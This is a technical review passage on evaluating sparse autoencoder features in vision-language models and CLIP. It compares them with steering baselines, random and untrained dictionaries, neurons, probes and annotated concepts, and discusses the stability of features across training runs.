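On CV-Bench, a benchmark for counting and spatial questions, NeuronEye raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 78.5% to 81.6%. That model gained the most on distance questions, at 9.5 points. LLaVA-1.6-7B gained 6.9 points on distance and 12.1 on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting and 3.3 on depth.

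The labels only determine how NeuronEye groups the features, so one can't attribute the gain to any single label. The trained components might also have learned to improve spatial answers using groups that make no sense to a person. This is plausible for distance, since Zhou found no good single feature for whether a worker was near an excavator in the same Qwen model. To test the labels, one could shuffle the features between groups and retrain the components. If most of the gain remained, it wouldn't come from grouping the features by meaning.

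### Comparing with prompts and difference-of-means vectors

Someone who wants a model to mention buses can usually just ask it to. Another simple option is to steer with a difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation on images with buses minus the average on images without them. This requires example images but no dictionary.

In language models, sparse features have compared badly with such methods. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering in two Gemma 2 models and found that prompting worked best and SAE features weren't competitive. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied later that year that researchers had been choosing features by the text that activates them, which is a poor guide to how they affect the output. After discarding features that did little to produce the intended effect, they got steering scores two to three times as high, competitive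 with methods that need labelled examples. The "chair" feature that produced a chairman suggests that features labelled from images need the same kind of selection.

Few direct comparisons exist for vision-language models, and their results are mixed. Rajaram and colleagues replaced a difference-of-means vector with 20 SAE features and steered LLaVA-NeXT about as well. This shows that the dictionary captured what made the vector effective, but they chose the features to match a vector they had already built.

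Chatzoudis and colleagues offer a comparison in CLIP. For each test image, they retrieved 50 similar training images and split them into two groups by CLIP's own predictions. They steered with the difference between the groups' average activations, or with the difference between their average SAE features, decoded back into a vector. The table gives classification accuracy:

| Dataset | Encoder | No steering | Difference of means | Difference of SAE features |
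|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/32 | 61.07% | 77.22% | 77.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 63.96% | 78.97% | 79.14% |
| Birds | ViT-B/32 | 51.76% | 47.89% | 52.81% |
| Birds | ViT-B/16 | 55.06% | 53.95% | 57.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 56.64% | 74.06% | 72.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 61.08% | 76.79% | 76.92% |

The SAE has a clear advantage only on birds. Because the decoder is linear, the decoded difference is the difference between the groups' average reconstructions, multiplied by a constant. If the SAE reconstructed its inputs perfectly, both methods would give the same direction, so any difference in direction comes from what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

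The steps may also differ in length. CLIP's predictions are often wrong for birds, so a shorter step would do less harm there, whichever method produced it. To rule out step length as the explanation, a comparison should vary the strength of each method and match them at strengths that damage the model's other answers equally. A single fixed value of α can favour either method just by making its vector longer.

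Prompting is the right baseline for a claim that steering is useful, but it says little about whether a feature's label is correct. A "bus" feature may steer LLaVA less reliably than an instruction and still represent buses. A better test of the label is to compare the feature with other features and random directions of the same length, which should rarely make LLaVA mention a bus at strengths where its answers remain coherent.

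## Comparing dictionaries with random features, neurons and probes

An SAE returns a full dictionary whatever activations it receives, and among tens of thousands of features some will fit a human concept by chance. A feature therefore counts as a discovery only if something simpler wouldn't have done as well. Researchers use four baselines to check this:

| Baseline | What a good result rules out |
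|---|---|
| Random directions or an untrained SAE | With so many candidates, some would fit the concept by luck |
| An SAE trained on a model with random weights | The features reflect patterns in the images, not anything the model learned |
| The model's own neurons | The dictionary was unnecessary because the neurons were just as readable |
| A linear probe trained on labels | The activations hold much more about the concept than the feature captures |

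A dictionary should clearly beat the first three baselines. The probe is closer to an upper limit, so coming near it is a good result.

The comparison needs the baseline with random weights because even an untrained network produces different vectors for red and blue patches. An SAE could therefore find a "red" feature that does not come from the model's training. Heap et al. (2025) describe this problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

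Li used a weaker control on image encoders, training SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. For each encoder, Li matched 640 features from ordinary dictionaries with counterparts in these SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs. Ablating the counterpart reproduced the original effect in none of the pairs for SigLIP and in one for DINOv2. The features therefore depend on more than the correlations between the activations' entries. An untrained network is still worth testing as a control, because it would preserve much more of the image than these random vectors do.

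### Human ratings in LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues asked expert raters to judge SAE features and neurons at language layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each one, the raters saw examples from every tenth of its activation range, with images and text shown separately. They described what the images shared and what the texts shared, or marked the feature or neuron as uninterpretable. A feature or neuron counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched.

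The SAE features were only slightly more interpretable than the neurons, and both were highly interpretable at all five layers. Both were more often multimodal in later layers. Since the neurons show this trend too, it probably reflects the model and not how the SAEs were trained.

The samples are too small to detect a slight difference in interpretability between features and neurons. The paper mentions 25 features and 50 neurons from the five layers "for a total of 250 features", but 75 per layer would make 375. If the numbers are per layer and 80% of each group is truly interpretable, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 percentage points in one layer, or about 9 over all five.

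Far more neurons than dictionary features were interpretable only for text, so the dictionary might be more useful for finding visual features than the overall ratings suggest.

In another comparison, Rajaram and colleagues found that SAE features worked better than neurons for approximating the difference between two ImageNet classes as a sparse sum. Individual neurons can thus be easy to describe even when the model spreads a concept such as "pizza" over many of them.

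### Why CLIP's neurons score so much lower

Pach and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that the best neuron in every CLIP layer they tested had a monosemanticity score of 0.01, while the best features of Matryoshka dictionaries of the same width scored 0.82 to 0.86. In the final output, about 90% of the features at equal width outscored the neurons, so the advantage doesn't come from having more features to choose from.

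Much of the contrast with LLaVA-NeXT may come from how monosemanticity is scored. The score weights pairs of images by activation, so a neuron's strongest images have little effect on it when the neuron is also somewhat active on almost all the others.

Suppose a neuron's activations on 50,000 images follow a bell curve, so that the average rescaled activation is about 0.5. The 16 images that activate it most form 120 pairs with a combined weight of about 100, out of a total of roughly 310 million for all pairs. If all 16 images showed the same koala, a person looking at them would call it a koala neuron, but the score would rise by less than a millionth.

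Sparsity alone can't produce a high score, however. A feature that fired on a random 2.6% of images (20 active features out of 768) would score about as low as a neuron, because random images aren't alike. The SAE features must therefore fire on similar images. The neurons' strongest activations may be just as coherent, which one could test by keeping only the top 2.6% of each neuron's activations, setting the rest to zero and recomputing the score. Doing the same with random directions would show how much of the result needs no training.

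The studies also differ in what they call a neuron. Pach and colleagues used the coordinates of CLIP's activation vectors, and there is little reason to expect these to line up with concepts. Rajaram and colleagues don't say whether they rated such coordinates or the hidden units inside each layer. Hidden units pass through a nonlinear function one at a time, so the model is more likely to use them individually. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from either how large the advantage of features over neurons would be under a common measure.

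In CLIP, widening the dictionary raised scores overall up to an expansion factor of 4. Scores then fell, and the widest dictionary scored lower than the equal-width one, although the number of high-scoring features kept growing.

### Testing features against annotated concepts

The monosemanticity score also does badly in a test with untrained dictionaries. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used only images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, training SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of two datasets. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped wing, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled for objects.

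In one comparison on CLIP embeddings, trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations had similar average monosemanticity scores. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, which tests whether similar images stay close together after encoding.

An untrained SAE might therefore also outscore CLIP's neurons. The score has less room to vary on CUB, where every image shows a bird, but it also failed on COCO, whose images are much more varied. The average could still hide a minority of very coherent features.

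Klotz and colleagues propose comparing features with the annotations directly. They treat each feature as on or off for an image and compute its F1 score for an attribute:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{images with the attribute where the feature fires}}{\text{images where the feature fires} + \text{images with the attribute}}$$

The method also builds groups of up to three features, because several features may share one attribute. Suppose 100 photographs show striped wings. Feature A fires on 40 of them and nowhere else, for an F1 score of 80/140, or 0.57. The method then removes those 40 photographs from the target and looks for the feature that best fits the other 60. If feature B fires on 40 of these and on 10 photographs without striped wings, the pair fires on 90 photographs, 80 of them correctly. Its F1 score is 160/190, or 0.84.

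Larger dictionaries find better matches by luck, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE.

A good match could still come from something that accompanies the attribute, such as a background. The researchers therefore used an image editor to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute or object, and people checked the results. If an umbrella disappears from a street scene, the features matched to "umbrella" should switch off. The score for this test is

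$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where each Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched feature is on, for attributes added and removed. If the umbrella features switch off in 60% of the pairs and on in 5%, Δ_rem is −0.55. COCO has only removals, so Δ_add is zero and the score is 0.55.

Both measures were much lower for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and the score on edited images fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the features for annotated concepts in trained image dictionaries are not due to chance. Groups of features consistently matched the annotations better than single features did. All the dictionaries scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings, so they recovered only part of the available information.

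A wider dictionary could match the annotations better and still respond worse to the edits. On CUB, TopK's match to the annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but its response to the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the response declined beyond roughly 512 to 1,024 features for TopK and BatchTopK, but only at 4,096 for JumpReLU. Matryoshka did best at 2,048 but scored lower overall.

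Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes, but their dictionaries are much smaller than usual. CLIP's embedding has 768 numbers, so a dictionary of 512 features is narrower than the vector it decomposes. CUB has only about 12,000 photographs, which may be too few for a wide dictionary. Wide dictionaries are also at a disadvantage if they split an attribute into ten features, because each group can contain at most three.

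### When measures of interpretability disagree

The choice of measure also matters when comparing trained dictionaries with each other. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on images in 27 configurations: three SAE types, three image encoders and three datasets. Besides the usual measures, they adapted a test from language models that checks whether a feature's label predicts its activations:

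1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA-1.5 caption every square.
2. Show a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and ask it for the common concept.
3. Give a language model that concept and the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activations.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

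All the dictionaries reconstructed their inputs well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance. The average label-prediction score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the average monosemanticity score from 0.0004 to 0.106. The configuration with the best label-prediction score had a monosemanticity score of only 0.001. Across all 27 configurations, the reported averages for the two measures have a correlation of about −0.33, so configurations that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

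They might still agree on which features within one dictionary are better, since a correlation between averages doesn't test this. Some of these dictionaries are also hardly sparse. About half of all features are active on each patch in the ReLU dictionaries, and about a fifth in the TopK ones. Low monosemanticity scores are unsurprising in such dictionaries, for the same reason as with neurons.

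Two results give the label-prediction test some support. With the captions shuffled, the score in one configuration fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. In a survey of 16 people, the model's scores correlated with the people's scores at 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered two features and 14 usable images. A low score can also come from a poor caption. If LLaVA-1.5 doesn't mention a texture, the language model can't predict a feature that responds to it.

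### Dictionaries with random parts

The most discouraging results come from language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first ran a test on artificial data where they knew the right answer, then ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

Each vector in the artificial data had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions. The SAEs trained on these vectors also had 3,200 features. When every direction was equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A dictionary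 can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

On the real models, ordinary SAEs were compared with three restricted versions. The first has a decoder with fixed random directions, the second has an encoder with fixed random directions, and the third has decoder directions that can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, and the sparsity settings and SAE types vary between rows.

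| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels at predicting when a feature fires | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

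Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their conclusion is convincing for concept detection. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best of 73,728 random detectors achieves three quarters of the trained dictionary's improvement over that baseline. Anyone who searches a large dictionary for a "bus" feature should also run the same search on random directions.

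The comparison is less damaging to the trained SAE on the other measures. The version that comes closest to it isn't really random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given direction at right angles to that point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With a fully random decoder, explained variance and fact editing both drop clearly. The SAE with a random encoder also had a smaller share of readable features, with only about 30% reaching a label accuracy above 0.7.

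Li's controls provide a partial comparison for images. At DINOv2 layer 6, SAEs with fixed random decoder directions explained 81.5% of the variance, against 89.5% for trained SAEs. In SigLIP, the figures were 86.0% and 90.4%. The random-decoder SAEs also had far more active features per token, 1,177 against 552 in DINOv2 and 929 against 223 in SigLIP, so the gap in explained variance would probably be wider at equal sparsity.

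### When two training runs find different features

Even a dictionary that beats every baseline may depend on its random starting weights. To check this, researchers usually match the features from two training runs one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximises the total cosine similarity between paired decoder directions.

The best overall pairing can separate two features that are each other's closest match. Suppose features A and B from one run have these similarities to features 1 and 2 from another:

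| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.65. Looking up a feature's nearest neighbour as well can therefore prevent the mistaken conclusion that the feature has no good counterpart.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.16 in SigLIP2. The 512 most active features averaged 0.92, so the other 3,584 can average only about 0.05, no better than the algorithm would achieve with random directions. The artificial data showed the same pattern, with common features recovered and rare ones missed. The most active features also stayed much the same when the researchers varied the mix of images and text in the training data. A feature for buses is therefore more likely to reappear in another run than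 one for a single printed word.

Two features with similar directions may still fire on different patches, so Li compared the effects of ablating them and found that the effects agreed for 12% to 70% of pairs.

The simplest remedy is to keep only features that recur in several runs, but this discards most rare concepts. A narrower dictionary can also help, as halving the width did in DINOv2. Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that subspaces spanned by groups of features can recur where single features don't, though a subspace is harder to label. Choi and colleagues, also cited by Li, made concepts more consistent between runs by optimising the activations for each input separately and adding a constraint to training.

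Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, build each decoder direction as a weighted average of real activations to make dictionaries more stable. But according to Li, Brzozowski and Chung, that stability comes from how the SAEs are initialised and from the metric used to score it. A dictionary whose decoder directions were fixed at the same random values in every run would be perfectly stable and would reveal nothing about the model, so a more stable method still has to pass the comparisons with random features.

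### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Linear probes do better than single features in most of these tests, but someone has to choose the concept and label examples first. Researchers can train a probe for each of CUB's 312 attributes, but not for a trait the annotators never thought of. Training a dictionary doesn't require chosen concepts or labels. Stevens and colleagues' dictionary, for example, learned a CLIP feature for Brazil without any country labels.

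Tests against annotations can't detect a dictionary's meaningful features if the dataset has no labels for them. If CUB has no label for a bird's wet feathers, even a perfect "wet feathers" feature won't match any label, so a poor match doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless.

Dictionaries and probes work well in sequence. Once a dictionary feature appears to represent a concept, researchers can collect new images with and without that concept, train a probe on some of them, and test the probe, the feature and the best of many random directions on the rest. If the feature detects the concept nearly as well as the probe and clearly better than the random direction, the dictionary has found the concept without using labels.

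A dictionary may also provide no useful hypotheses. Rajaram and colleagues made small edits to images that caused LLaVA-NeXT to answer with a different class, hoping that a few SAE features would explain the switch. These edits usually affected hundreds of features, although an average token activates only about five, and the features that changed most had no evident connection to either class. A probe wouldn't have helped either, because nobody knew which concept to label.
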